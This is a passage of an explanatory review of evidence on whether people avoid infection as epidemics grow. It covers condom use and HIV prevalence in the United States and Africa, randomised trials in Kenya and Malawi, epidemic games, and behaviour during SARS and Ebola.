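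Which men cut back matters more than the average reduction. If a tenth of men have 50 partners a year, the others have two, and only the others halve their number, the average reduction per man is 45 percent, but the total number of partnerships falls by only 13 percent. A survey that reports the first figure would make the slowing effect look three times as strong as it is.

### Condoms in states with more AIDS

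Young Americans in general faced a much smaller risk. Ahituv, Hotz and Philipson (1996), in *The Responsiveness of the Demand for Condoms*, compared condom use with the number of AIDS cases per head in each person's state. Their data came from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which questions the same people repeatedly. They used 8,924 respondents aged 25 to 27. These are the shares who had used condoms in the previous month:

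| States, by AIDS prevalence | 1984 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 8.5 percent | 12.0 percent |
| Second quarter | 8.2 percent | 15.9 percent |
| Third quarter | 7.5 percent | 17.8 percent |
| Highest quarter | 9.8 percent | 19.4 percent |

In 1984 the differences in condom use between states were no larger than chance would produce. By 1990 use had risen by 3.5 percentage points in the states with the least AIDS and by 9.6 points in those with the most. Between 1986 and 1990 condom use also grew faster where AIDS was growing faster. Married people, who had less reason to worry, did not respond. Ahituv and colleagues estimate that rising prevalence explains more than half of the increase in condom use among these young adults in the second half of the 1980s.

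In the study, a one percent rise in AIDS prevalence appears to have raised the probability of using a condom by up to about half a percentage point. The estimates seem to be changes in that probability per unit of the logarithm of prevalence, and the largest is 0.507. Philipson's summary of the study puts the increase in the propensity to use a condom at up to 50 percent. That can't be a proportional increase, because a 10 percent rise in prevalence would then multiply condom use more than fiftyfold.

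The effect on the epidemic depends on how much unprotected sex falls. Where a third of people use condoms, about the highest share in any group Philipson tabulates, an increase of half a percentage point cuts the number who don't by about 0.75%. So even the largest estimate corresponds to an elasticity of roughly 0.75. A response that large would slow transmission considerably, but the risk to each uninfected person would still rise with prevalence.

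The estimated elasticities for 1984 and 1986 were negative, meaning that people in states with more AIDS used condoms less, other things equal. Philipson reads this as a sign that low condom use had helped the epidemic to spread. If so, the same effect was probably still present in 1990, and the later estimates understate how much people responded.

The comparison is also biased in the other direction, because states with many cases had more local news about AIDS and more public health campaigns. Philipson admits that studies of this kind do not show how people learned of the risk. Drugstore records suggest that official information mattered. Moran, Janes and colleagues (1990), in *Increase in condom sales following AIDS education and publicity, United States*, found that annual condom sales rose from 240 million in 1986 to 299 million in 1988, with the biggest jump in 1987, after the Surgeon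 General's report on AIDS. The report reached every state, so it can't by itself explain the gap between them, but people in the worst-hit states may have paid more attention to it.

An earlier version of the study, Ahituv, Hotz and Philipson (1994), *Will the AIDS Epidemic be Self-Limiting?*, found that people had switched to condoms from every other form of contraception, including forms that prevent pregnancy more reliably.

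### Choosing partners

People can also lower their risk without having less sex, by choosing partners who are less likely to be infected. In *An Empirical Examination of the Implications of Assortative Matching*, Dow and Philipson (1996) measured how strongly partners were matched by HIV status among unmarried people aged 20 to 44 in San Francisco neighbourhoods with large Black and Hispanic populations. An infected person was more than twice as likely as an uninfected one to have an infected partner. They estimated that this matching cut new infections by about a third.

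A simple case shows where the third comes from. About half of the sample was infected. If people paired off at random, half of all couples would have one infected and one uninfected partner, and only those couples can produce a new infection. If infected people were instead exactly twice as likely as uninfected people to have an infected partner, the probabilities would be two thirds and one third. Mixed couples would then make up a third of all couples instead of half, a reduction of one third.

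At a prevalence of 1 percent, the same preference, with infected people still twice as likely to have infected partners, reduces the number of mixed couples by only about 1 percent. Sorting of this strength would therefore protect people where HIV is already common, but would hardly delay an epidemic at the start.

It is also unclear how much of the sorting came from caution. One partner may have infected the other, although Dow and Philipson tried to account for this and thought there were few such couples. A more likely problem is that people pair up with others of their own age, neighbourhood and social circle. Prevalence differs between circles, so infected people would be more likely to have infected partners even if nobody considered HIV when choosing a partner.

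### Uganda and Zimbabwe

The best-known claims of large changes in behaviour come from Africa. In *Population-Level HIV Declines and Behavioral Risk Avoidance in Uganda*, Stoneburner and Low-Beer (2004) reported that HIV prevalence in Uganda had fallen by 70 percent since the early 1990s and linked this to a 60 percent reduction in casual sex. They compared the effect to that of a vaccine that works in 80 percent of people. They argued that Ugandans were unusual in talking about AIDS with people they knew, and that other African countries had seen no change of the same size despite widespread condom use.

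Since people do not recover from HIV, prevalence in a population falls only when infected people die or leave, or when uninfected people join. A decline therefore reflects both past and present infections. Prevalence among young people is a better guide to new infections, because most infected young people caught the virus recently. Alsan and Cutler (2010), in *The ABCDs of Health*, built a simulation from Ugandan data of the period and attributed 57 percent of the drop among young women, whose prevalence fell most, to starting to have sex later. Condom use by high-risk men accounted for 30 percent and the deaths of older men for 16 percent. On this account, avoidance caused most of the decline, but a noticeable part came from infected men dying before they could pass the virus on.

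Adult HIV prevalence in Zimbabwe fell from an estimated 29 percent in 1997 to 16 percent in 2007. *A Surprising Prevention Success* (Halperin, Mugurungi and colleagues, 2011) reviewed the available evidence and associated the decline with changes in behaviour. As a rough calculation, if everyone died ten years after infection and the population were otherwise stable, everyone who had the virus in 1997 would have died by 2007. New infections would have replaced a little over half of them. That is a large slowdown, but about one adult in six would still have caught the virus within the decade.

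It is harder to say why the epidemic slowed. The decline happened during severe political and economic disruption, and a man who has lost his income may support fewer partners whatever he thinks about AIDS. New infections would also have fallen somewhat without any change in behaviour, once the people at highest risk had been infected. National prevalence figures cannot separate these causes, but a study that tests and interviews the same people over time can separate them better. *Documenting and explaining the HIV decline in east Zimbabwe* (Gregson, Mugurungi and colleagues, 2017) describes one such study, which was set up in 12 places in Manicaland province to record both new infections and sexual behaviour.

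Uganda ran a prevention campaign in the 1980s, which may have prompted the changes in behaviour, so its experience is not clear evidence that people react to prevalence of their own accord. The economist Emily Oster has questioned whether the campaign caused the decline in HIV rates, which she describes as temporary.

### The puzzle of the weak response

Most studies of other African countries had found that people changed their behaviour little, although the risk there was far greater than in most of the United States. Oster (2007), in *HIV and Sexual Behavior Change*, asked whether this might be a sensible response to their circumstances. HIV kills about ten years after infection. A man who would otherwise live another eleven years loses one year to it, while a man who would otherwise live another fifty loses forty. The first man therefore has a much higher reservation prevalence. In her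 model, higher income also lowers reservation prevalence, because a richer man loses more by dying early.

Risky sex spreads HIV, so Oster could not measure the response just by comparing sexual behaviour with infection rates. She used distance from the middle of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, near where the earliest known cases occurred. The virus spreads from person to person, so it reached distant places later and, on average, had infected fewer people there. If distance affects sexual behaviour only through HIV, comparing near and far places shows how HIV changes behaviour.

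In the 2007 version, which covers nine countries, the average response was in the expected direction but small and statistically insignificant. Richer people responded more, as did people who were less likely to die of other causes. By a rough calibration that allows for income and life expectancy, African men responded about as strongly as gay men in the United States.

The published version, Oster (2012), *HIV and sexual behavior change*, finds stronger evidence of behaviour change using better data, from household surveys in 14 countries that tested people's blood and asked about sex. The plain correlation is still the opposite of what avoidance would produce, with the share of people who have more than one partner up to 0.4 percentage points higher where prevalence is twice as high. When distance is used as the source of variation in prevalence, a doubling of prevalence reduces the share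 of married people with several partners by about 20 percent, and the share with several partners and no condom by about 30 percent. Results for unmarried people are weaker and less consistent.

Those figures correspond to elasticities of about 0.3 and 0.5 in a population whose behaviour had seemed not to respond at all. Auld found similar elasticities for San Francisco.

In the 2012 results, people's response to HIV depended heavily on their life expectancy. Oster used climate to predict how many months of malaria a place has each year, since climate does not depend on how careful the residents are. In places with no malaria, a doubling of HIV prevalence reduced risky behaviour among married people by around 60 percent, an elasticity of about 1.3. In places with more than seven months of malaria, risky behaviour rose with prevalence. Her model does not predict this increase, since a person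 with few years to lose should ignore HIV. The increase could reflect fatalism, or the method may not have removed all of the reverse causation.

She also compared young women with older women, because death in childbirth shortens young women's life expectancy much more. Where childbirth was especially dangerous, young women had responded less to HIV than older women, after allowing for the difference between younger and older men in the same areas. People in areas with better knowledge of how HIV spreads did not respond more, perhaps because most people already knew. She no longer tests income, which had been half of the explanation in 2007.

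These results all depend on the assumption about distance. Zambia, about 1,000 kilometres from Oster's starting point, had a prevalence of 14 percent, and Senegal, at 4,700 kilometres, had less than 1 percent, but the two countries also differ in many other ways. Oster allowed for region, latitude, longitude and religion. She also checked that people over 45, who had grown up before the epidemic, were no more likely to have had sex before marriage in near places than in far ones. This supports the assumption, but only for the past behaviour of one generation. Her results change somewhat if she places the epidemic's origin in Kinshasa instead of the middle of the country.

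### When treatment made infection less deadly

If people avoid HIV because it is deadly, they should take more risks when it becomes less deadly. Effective combinations of antiretroviral drugs arrived in late 1996. Mechoulan (2007), in *Risky Sexual Behavior, Testing, and HIV Treatments*, examined data on a high-risk population in San Francisco from 1994 to 2002. He found that risky sex increased sharply after the drugs appeared, and he attributes the increase to them.

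Risk-taking rose only among people who got tested, and fell among those who did not. This partly fits the theory, because treatment helps only those who find out they are infected, so it makes infection less harmful mainly for people who test. But the people in each group may have changed. If bolder men began to test and more cautious men stopped, the same split would appear with no change in how many risks anyone took, and the proportion who test could stay the same, as it did.

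The timing supports Mechoulan's explanation better than it supports fatigue, which should build up gradually. But the evidence is a before-and-after comparison in one city, where people had changed their behaviour unusually early.

More risk-taking need not mean more infections. The number of people an infected person goes on to infect depends on three things:

contacts per year × chance of transmission per contact × years of life with the virus

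Treatment lowers the chance of transmission per contact and lengthens the time an infected person lives. Suppose it cuts transmission by 80 percent and doubles the remaining years of life. Each infected person then causes 40 percent as many infections as before, and contacts would have to rise to two and a half times their earlier level to cancel the gain. If the drug cut transmission by only a third, each person would cause more infections than before even if contacts stayed the same. In a talk reported by the news service aidsmap, the epidemiologist M. J. Wawer raised the possibility that prevalence in Uganda could rise if the drugs reduced deaths by more than they reduced infectiousness, especially if people also took more risks.

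Once treatment is available, prevalence is also a poor guide to the risk of infection. Treatment raises prevalence by keeping infected people alive longer, but it makes some of them less likely to infect others. People who respond to prevalence would therefore become more careful even as sex became safer.

A preventive drug, which uninfected people take, lowers the chance of catching HIV rather than the harm of infection. This raises the reservation prevalence, so some people will give up condoms. Suppose a drug blocks 90 percent of transmission and everyone who takes it stops using condoms. People who always used condoms are then at slightly greater risk than before, while people who never used them have a tenth of their old risk. If condoms had given complete protection, infections in the whole group would fall as long as more than a tenth of its members had not been using them. Other sexually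 transmitted infections, which the drug does not block, would increase.

That is only what the theory predicts. Mechoulan's data end in 2002, ten years before the United States approved a drug to prevent HIV infection, and how people respond to a treatment is an uncertain guide to how they would respond to a preventive drug. People who take a preventive drug have to decide in advance that they are at risk, so they are likely to differ from people who become less careful because a treatment exists.

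### What people will tell an interviewer

Much of this evidence comes from people's answers to questions about sex, which are unreliable. In a closed population with equal numbers of men and women, both should report the same average number of opposite-sex partners outside marriage, because each partnership adds one to both totals. In Oster's 14 countries, men report about 0.37 such partners in the past year and women about 0.11. Household surveys miss some sex workers, and some men's partners are younger or older than the women surveyed, which could explain part of the gap. But a threefold gap still suggests that many women leave partners out, or that men add them.

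Oster replies that misreporting does no harm if it is equally common everywhere, and she relies mainly on whether people had more than one partner, which she thinks they are less likely to lie about than the number of partners. But HIV itself may change what people admit. Where many have died of AIDS and every clinic has a poster about faithfulness, having several partners is more shameful to admit. Reported risky behaviour would then fall as prevalence rose, just as it would if people were avoiding infection, even if they behaved as before. Memory was a further problem in the 1983 San Francisco survey, which asked men to recall one particular month a year earlier, before many of them had started to worry.

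Sales and medical records do not depend on people answering surveys honestly. The rise in American condom sales supports what young people told the national survey, although a sale does not show who used the condom or with whom. Gonorrhoea spreads in the same way as HIV and shows up within days, so it is a useful check on recent behaviour. In the doctoral dissertation *Three Essays on the Effect of Incarceration, Drug Use and Abortion Legalization*, Cunningham (2007) found that for every 100 deaths from AIDS, the gonorrhoea rate among Black Americans fell by 7 cases per 100,000. Fear of AIDS could have caused this fall by leading people to have safer sex, but the deaths alone would also have lowered the rate, because some of those who died had been among the people most likely to catch and pass on gonorrhoea.

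## Experiments: telling people their risk, and simulated epidemics

A randomised trial avoids the reverse causation that complicates surveys of HIV and sexual behaviour. The researcher chooses at random who is told about a risk, so apart from what they are told, the groups differ only by chance.

### Older partners in Kenya

*Do Teenagers Respond to HIV Risk Information* (Dupas 2011) studied 328 primary schools in western Kenya. In 71 of them, chosen at random, someone from a charity held a 40-minute session with the eighth graders, who were about 15. The pupils watched a short film about "sugar daddies", older men who give girls money or presents in return for sex. They also saw that in the nearby city of Kisumu, 4 percent of boys aged 15 to 19 had HIV, compared with 28 percent of men aged 25 to 29. Only 29 percent of the girls had known that men over 25 were more likely to be infected than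 teenage boys.

Dupas used pregnancies to measure unprotected sex because people misreport sex in interviews. In the schools without the talk, 5.4 percent of girls became pregnant or had a child within a year. The talk lowered this by 1.5 percentage points, or 28 percent, though the result is significant only at the 10 percent level. The reduction came from fewer pregnancies by older men. For every 100 pregnancies in the comparison schools, 48 were by men more than five years older than the girl and 52 by other partners. Among the same number of girls in the schools with the talk, there were 18 and 54. Pregnancies by older men therefore fell by 62 percent, but the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 29 to 92 percent, since Dupas had the partner's age for only 134 girls.

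Half of the 328 schools, also chosen at random, received teacher training in the national HIV curriculum, which told pupils to avoid sex until marriage. Their teachers mentioned HIV more often and their pupils knew more about it, but pregnancies did not fall. The girls apparently responded to learning which partners were riskier. (The film may have contributed by making older men look like predators, and Dupas could not separate its effect from that of the figures.)

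The effect on the girls' risk of HIV is less certain. Among those who went on to secondary school, 29 percent of girls who had heard the talk said they had had sex, compared with 19 percent of girls who had not. Almost none of the first group's regular partners were more than five years older than the girls, compared with 7 percent of the second group's. At the Kisumu rates, the average partner's chance of being infected falls from about 6 to 4 percent, while the share of girls having sex rises by half. These changes roughly cancel out unless the girls also used condoms more. They said they did, but the difference could be due to chance. The gain should be larger among girls who left school, who were more likely to have older partners. Dupas had no data on HIV infections, which are too rare at this age for a trial of this size to detect a difference.

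The seventh-grade girls at the same schools had not heard the talk, and those who became pregnant were 17 percentage points more likely to have a partner over ten years older. Dupas suggests that men the eighth-graders turned down may have approached these younger girls instead. If so, some of the contact that the talk prevented moved to girls who knew less about the danger.

### Learning who is infected in Malawi

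Thornton (2008), in *The Demand for, and Impact of, Learning HIV Status*, studied 2,812 people in rural Malawi who accepted an HIV test at home in 2004 and had to go to a nearby tent for the result. Each drew a voucher worth between nothing and three dollars, redeemable at the tent. One dollar was about a day's wage. Of those who drew nothing, 34 percent collected their result, compared with more than twice that share of those who drew some money. The draw therefore influenced who knew their status, independently of how careful they were.

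Two months later, interviewers gave 1,524 of these people about 30 cents each and offered them cheap condoms. Sexually active people with HIV who had learned their result were three times as likely to buy condoms as those who had not, but they bought only two more on average. Learning of a negative result had no significant effect on purchases. The result for people with HIV comes from a small group, since only 4.8 percent of the follow-up sample, or about 73 people, had HIV, and not all of them had a partner.

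This does not fit Posner and Philipson's rule, under which only the people who learned they were healthy should have become more careful. Thornton's infected participants seem to have wanted to protect their partners, at least a little. They also received about half an hour of counselling with their results, so the advice may have mattered as much as the diagnosis.

The epidemic models depend on how people respond to prevalence, which is different from their own status. *Learning from Others' HIV Testing* comes closer to testing that response, with data from a Malawian experiment that also used random incentives. As more people in the community learned their results, others came to believe that AIDS had caused fewer deaths, and they used condoms less, as the theory of prevalence-elastic avoidance predicts.

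People in Malawi often overestimate mortality risks. The trial behind *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviors* gave Malawians aged 45 and over information about these risks, and a year later they were taking fewer sexual risks than the comparison group. The main reason was that they now expected people with HIV to live longer, which makes a new partner more likely to be infected. Their caution was also a response to perceived prevalence.

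### Kremer's argument and Kerwin's test

In 1996 the economist Michael Kremer pointed out that fear can make people less careful, because someone who expects to be infected anyway gains little from caution. Kerwin (2022), in *Scared Straight or Scared to Death*, turns this fatalism into a testable prediction. If each exposure carries a risk x, the chance of infection after n exposures is

1 − (1 − x)^n

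and one more exposure adds

x × (1 − x)^n

Suppose a person has four exposures that he cannot avoid, either because they have already happened or because he expects things like broken condoms. A fifth exposure then adds the following:

| Believed risk per exposure | Added chance of infection |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 6.6 percentage points |
| 20 percent | 8.2 percentage points |
| 50 percent | 3.1 percentage points |
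| 90 percent | 0.01 percentage points |

A person's reason to be careful grows with the risk he believes he faces up to about 20 percent, then shrinks. At 90 percent, he is almost certain that he is already infected or will be, so telling him that the risk is lower than he thinks should make him more cautious.

Kerwin tested this in 70 villages in southern Malawi in 2012. In half of them, chosen at random, interviewers told people that regular unprotected sex with an HIV-infected partner carries about a 10 percent risk of infection per year, or roughly one in a thousand per act. Most people had believed the risk was far higher. A Malawian school textbook mentions the transmission rate only through the story of a young woman who caught HIV the first time she had sex.

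Kerwin's team followed up with 1,292 people one to four months later. In the comparison villages, people thought on average that one unprotected act with an attractive local person carried a 35 percent risk. The information cut this perceived risk by about half, and sex acts in the past week rose by 11 percent. That implies an elasticity of roughly 0.14, lower than the 0.3 to 0.5 that Oster found for married people with several partners. However, the two studies measured different outcomes. Four fifths of Kerwin's participants were married, and how often a couple has sex may depend little on how risky they think sex with strangers is.

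The information had the opposite effect on the tenth of participants with the highest initial estimates, 112 people. It reduced sex by 49 percent among them, while raising it by 15 percent on average among the rest. So about 9 percent of the participants behaved, as a group, as Kremer's argument predicts, but the trial cannot show how many did so individually.

Some other evidence supports Kerwin's result. The reduction was larger among people who had been having more sex, and so had more past exposures, as the argument requires. Participants are also unlikely to have reported less sex to please the interviewer, who had just told them that sex was safer than they thought. But nearly half of the unadjusted difference among the 112 comes from an increase in the comparison group. Those who received the information went from 1.7 sex acts a week to 0.9, while those who did not went from 1.9 to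 2.6. Kerwin considers the increase consistent with fatalism, but it could be chance in a group this small.

The switch was also abrupt and came at a believed risk above 80 percent, but the formula implies a gradual change that starts much lower. Kerwin suggests that people may think of exposure as harmless up to some point and certain to infect them beyond it. The lottery randomly assigned the information but not people's initial beliefs, so some other difference between the most frightened people and the rest could explain their reaction. Kerwin's registry entry for the trial is dated 2020, eight years after the fieldwork, although he had used the same main outcome and measure of beliefs in a paper written before the trial.

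If the estimates are right, fatalism reduced the average response by perhaps a quarter. Fatalism would affect the epidemic more if fatalists had unusually many partners, but the evidence on this is mixed. They had been sexually active for longer, but were not having significantly more sex before the trial. When Kerwin separated beliefs about prevalence from beliefs about transmission, the fatalistic pattern came from beliefs about prevalence. A worsening epidemic could therefore produce more fatalists, which would weaken the avoidance that slows it. Kerwin also cites a survey experiment on COVID-19 by Akesson and colleagues, in which people who came to see the virus as more contagious were less willing to keep their distance. That experiment measured only what people said they would do.

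### Epidemics played for money

The field trials changed what people believed, but none of them observed an epidemic responding to the change. A game can include the whole loop. Chen, Griffith and colleagues (2013), in *Behavioral Responses to Epidemics in an Online Experiment*, recruited 106 people through online advertisements and split them at random between two versions of a game with 45 rounds. Players received a gift card for what they earned:

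- A healthy player earned 60 cents a round and an infected player 10 cents. An infection lasted four rounds.
- In each round, healthy players could buy complete protection, for 35 cents in one version and 45 cents in the other.
- Without protection, the chance of infection was 0.8 times the share of players infected.

Before choosing whether to buy protection, players saw the prevalence in the previous round. More of them bought protection when prevalence was higher, and this response was stronger where protection was cheaper. Players who had been infected more often when they went unprotected were more careful later. As the game went on, people became more willing to protect themselves if prevalence was high and less willing if it was low. Chen and colleagues call the decline in willingness fatigue. Prevalence stayed well below the level it would have reached if nobody had bought protection.

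Players bought protection more often than their earnings justified. In the version with more expensive protection, someone who always buys it makes 15 cents a round. Someone who never buys it and falls ill again after every recovery makes 60 cents once and 10 cents four times, an average of 20 cents a round. Protection therefore never pays in that version while prevalence is steady. In the cheaper version it pays only if prevalence stays above about 73 percent, but prevalence would level off at about 69 percent even if nobody bought protection. (Protection can pay at lower levels just before prevalence falls, because future healthy rounds are then worth more.) Players may have disliked gambling, misunderstood the odds or not wanted to be ill, even in a game.

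The design has weaknesses too. About a third of the players made an active choice in fewer than a fifth of the rounds, and the program recorded a missed choice as going unprotected. Each price had only one epidemic, so the difference between the two could be partly due to chance. Chen and colleagues also did not assign prevalence at random, since the players' own choices produced it.

*Disease avoidance threatens social cohesion in a large-scale social networking experiment* reports a much larger game, with 2,879 participants. Players earned money for keeping up useful social ties and lost some if they caught an infection. Avoiding infection also dominated decisions in this game, even though the penalty was fairly low. Players even avoided healthy people who had infected neighbours. Few players caught the disease, but many ended up in worse positions in the network.

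Players in these two games were careful even though the stakes were small. The games may exaggerate avoidance, because players can see the infection clearly and have little to do except respond to it. Dropping a contact also takes one click, while staying away from work for a month can leave someone unable to pay the rent. The strength of the response matters because, in an earlier model described in *Spontaneous social distancing in response to a simulated epidemic* (Kleczkowski, Maharaj and colleagues, 2015), strong caution suppressed an epidemic quickly, while moderate caution could prolong it without reducing its impact. A game is a poor way to predict how cautious a real population would be.

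### Corrupted Blood

In September 2005 an epidemic broke out by accident in the online game World of Warcraft. The developer, Blizzard, had added a monster that infected players' characters with a damaging spell called Corrupted Blood, which passed to anyone nearby. The spell was supposed to stay in one dungeon, but players' animal companions carried it into the cities. There it quickly killed weaker characters, and computer-controlled characters passed it on without dying. Blizzard tried and failed to impose quarantines, then ended the outbreak by changing the software.

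The epidemiologists Eric Lofgren and Nina Fefferman described the episode in 2007 in *The untapped potential of virtual game worlds to shed light on real world epidemics*. Some players fled the cities, some stayed to heal others, and some spread the infection on purpose. Others went to have a look, caught it and took it home. Models in which everyone weighs only their own risk leave out most of these reactions. But the outbreak had no comparison group, and the evidence about players' behaviour comes largely from their own accounts, so it can't be used to estimate how common each reaction was or how much avoidance slowed the spread. Dead characters could also return within minutes, so going to look or spreading the infection on purpose would probably be rarer in an epidemic that killed people.

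Researchers have since designed games that keep the live epidemic but control what players know. *Effect of local versus global risk and normative information on voluntary quarantine* is the protocol for a randomised trial in which people play an epidemic game through a phone app. The trial varies whether players learn about local or overall risk and what they hear about other people's behaviour, then records who chooses to quarantine. This would test the assumption in some models that local information makes people more cautious, though players would still give up time in a game rather than wages.

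## SARS and Ebola: records of short, lethal outbreaks

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) and Ebola killed many of the people who caught them, so the stakes were far higher than in any experiment. The SARS epidemic of 2003 and the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 ended while almost everyone was still susceptible. Immunity therefore can't explain why they declined, though it might for a more widespread infection. It is still hard to separate the effects of what frightened people did from the effects of what hospitals and governments did in the same weeks.

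### Hong Kong in 2003

SARS, a severe pneumonia caused by a coronavirus, infected 1,755 people in Hong Kong between March and June 2003. *Monitoring community responses to the SARS epidemic in Hong Kong* (2003) reports ten telephone surveys of 1,397 residents in total, from day 10 to day 62 of the outbreak. According to the summary in *Population Adherence to Infection Control Behaviors*, about 95 percent of people took more care over hand hygiene during those months, over 80 percent avoided crowded places, and more people wore masks. Schools and some public places closed, but there was no lockdown.

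Each survey reached about 140 people on average, so chance alone could shift a figure of 80 percent by 7 points either way. People may also have been reluctant to tell an interviewer that they were not washing their hands. Laboratory records offer a check. Lo, Tsang and colleagues (2005), in *Respiratory Infections during SARS Outbreak, Hong Kong, 2003*, compared the share of specimens that tested positive for other respiratory viruses in 2003 with the five years before. The share fell significantly for various viruses, which suggests that people really had changed their habits. (It would also have fallen if worried doctors had sent in more specimens from patients without a virus.)

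Epidemiologists who fitted a transmission model to the first 1,512 cases estimated how much these changes, along with others, slowed the virus. Leaving out two very large clusters, they put the initial reproduction number at 2.7. By 1 April the rate at which a patient infected others had fallen to 6 percent of its original level, and patients were reaching hospital sooner, which cut transmission by a further 11 percent. Together these give

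Rt = 2.7 × 0.06 × 0.89 = 0.14

At that value, a hundred cases lead to 14, then 2, then probably none.

The estimated 94 percent fall reflects better infection control in hospitals as well as reduced contact between people. Transmission in hospitals had accounted for about half of the initial reproduction number. The timing also suggests that the public was not responsible for all of the decline. In the model, the rate had fallen to 37 percent of its original level by 12 March, enough to bring the reproduction number from 2.7 down to 1, but Hong Kong had reported its first cases only on 11 March. Few residents can have changed their habits that quickly. The model's dates are approximate, because it allowed the rate only three values over the whole period.

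The epidemiologists warned that infections could rise again if people relaxed. Infections did not rise again, and the epidemic ended with well over 99.9 percent of the population uninfected. The 1/R0 limit did not apply because Rt stayed low long enough for the last chains of infection to die out.

People in Hong Kong remained cautious after the SARS outbreak ended. *SARS-related Perceptions in Hong Kong* (Lau, Yang and colleagues, 2005) surveyed residents in June 2003 and January 2004. More than 70 percent said they would stay away from hospitals or mainland China to avoid catching SARS, and about 70 percent would wear masks in public if it returned. Such intentions can fade. *Population Adherence to Infection Control Behaviors* cites research on bird flu in which the share of people who expected to wear masks if the disease began spreading from person to person fell from 74 to 44 percent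 between 2005 and 2008. Bird flu killed nobody in Hong Kong during that period.

### Taiwan's empty clinics

In Taiwan, 312 people had confirmed SARS and 82 died, out of a population of about 23 million. In *Learning during a crisis*, Bennett, Chiang and Malani (2015) used medical insurance claims to study how everyone else reacted. Outpatient visits fell by more than 30 percent within weeks, and the drop was nearly as large in townships with no cases as in those with some. Visits didn't return to normal until September, three months after the last probable case.

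Bennett and colleagues put the risk of dying from SARS at no more than seven in ten million per medical visit. Even with a high value placed on a life, that risk adds about $2 to the cost of a visit. Patients behaved as if SARS had added nearly $18, judging by how they had responded to an earlier rise in fees.

People may have been responding partly to one another's behaviour. Bennett and colleagues treated patients of the same doctor as a peer group and compared long-standing residents with people who had moved to the area in 2001 or later. Both groups faced about the same tiny risk, but newcomers knew fewer of their neighbours. During SARS, long-standing residents followed changes in their peers' visits more closely than newcomers did. They responded most to the national case count, less to their peers, and least to cases in their own township.

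This comparison probably understates the influence of peers, because newcomers have some friends too. It also assumes that nothing else about the epidemic affected long-standing residents and newcomers differently, although the long-standing residents were on average seven years older. Bennett and colleagues also could not tell whether people learned about the risk from their peers or just copied them. In either case, people can greatly magnify a weak risk signal by watching each other, and models that tie avoidance to prevalence alone leave this out.

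Avoiding clinics probably reduced the spread of SARS, because so much transmission happened in hospitals. But about 520 more people than expected died of other causes during the epidemic, over six times the number who died of SARS. Bennett and colleagues consider missed medical care the most likely reason.

### The projection of 1.4 million Ebola cases

Ebola spreads through the bodily fluids of people who are ill or have died of it. In September 2014 Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues projected the course of the West African epidemic for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*. According to the CDC's *Questions and Answers* on the projection, without more interventions or changes in behaviour Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for underreporting.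 The whole epidemic, including Guinea, ended with just over 28,000 reported cases.

It is tempting to credit the difference to people's fear of Ebola. But the CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) gives separate figures for each country up to 27 December 2014:

| Country | Projected cases | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 226,000 | 8,012 |
| Sierra Leone | 7,600 | 9,409 |

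Sierra Leone had more cases than projected, which avoidance cannot explain, so the gap between projected and actual cases is not a measure of avoidance. The projection was evidently too low for Sierra Leone, and it could have been too high for the other country even without any change in behaviour.

A moderate change in transmission can also produce a gap as large as Liberia's, because its effect compounds with each generation of cases. If one infection leads to the next after about 15 days, there are eight generations between late August and late December. If each case infects a third fewer people, the eighth generation is (2/3)^8, or 4 percent, of the size it would have been.

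That change had several causes. The CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) on the updated figures lists new treatment units, home care kits and community education alongside changes in behaviour. The forecast may have helped bring in some of that aid. The forecast is therefore a poor guide to the effect of fear alone.

### Beds and behaviour in Lofa County

Lofa County in northern Liberia has more detailed records. Funk, Ciglenecki and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of control strategies and behavioural changes*, counted 466 confirmed and probable cases there. Cases peaked at 67 a week in late August 2014, and two months later there was one case in a week.

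Nearly everything that could have caused the decline happened in August. The government declared a state of emergency on 6 August, closing schools and markets, and some communities kept outsiders away. On 10 August a 100-bed treatment centre replaced one built for ten patients, which had held as many as 40. Telephone hotlines opened, teams collected patients and buried the dead safely, and health workers began visiting many more villages.

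Funk and colleagues fitted a model in which some patients seek care and others stay at home. They estimated that isolation, with a safe burial for those who died, cut the number of people a patient infected by 62 percent. If RC is the number infected by someone who stays at home and h is the share who seek care, then

Rt = RC × (1 − 0.62 × h)

Their median estimate of h rose from 36 percent in June to 87 percent in October. That lowers Rt from 0.78 to 0.46 times RC, a fall of about 40 percent, provided there are enough beds. They then asked how many cases there would have been if one thing had not changed:

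| What stays the same | Cases, relative to the fitted epidemic | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 beds | 4.7 times | 1.1 to 59 |
| Room for 40 patients | 1.4 times | 1.0 to 2.8 |
| Willingness to seek care | 1.9 times | 1.0 to 109 |

The intervals are too wide to conclude that beds had a larger effect than behaviour. The two also depend on each other, since beds don't help if patients hide, and patients who are willing to come in stay infectious at home if the beds are full.

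*The Role of Social Mobilization in Controlling Ebola Virus in Lofa County* (Fast, Mekaru and colleagues, 2015) gave behaviour a much larger role. The team simulated all 277,000 residents, each with about eight close contacts, and included the extra beds in every version. When they fitted the model to June and July and assumed no change in behaviour, the median simulation reached 13,411 reported cases by 1 November. When growing awareness shortened delays, made burials safer and reduced infection from each contact, the median was 835, close to the 912 cases in the weekly reports.

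Their larger estimate comes partly from how they built the model. Apart from beds, awareness was the only thing that could change during the outbreak, so its estimated effect includes that of anything else that slowed transmission, such as better contact tracing. The version with awareness also had more parameters to adjust, which makes a good fit easier. Even in this model, awareness could not end the outbreak alone. In simulations where early growth filled the beds, too few patients could be isolated and cases kept rising.

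Much of the change in behaviour was cooperation with organised teams rather than voluntary avoidance, though some of it may have begun without them. Funk and colleagues found that much of the rise in care-seeking seemed to come before health workers stepped up their visits, perhaps because people had seen the epidemic for themselves. However, their model assumed that willingness to seek care could change in only one direction, and the typical delay before admission lengthened from three days in June to five in July.

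Death records are more direct evidence of cooperation. From late June to early autumn, families reported more and more deaths at home, and from mid-August the share that tested positive for Ebola fell. People were evidently reporting deaths from other causes too, which they had little reason to do if they wanted to keep the burial teams away. According to *Epidemiological and Surveillance Response to Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak in Lofa County*, local authorities chose volunteers from the district to do the burials, and after initial difficulties no community buried its own dead.

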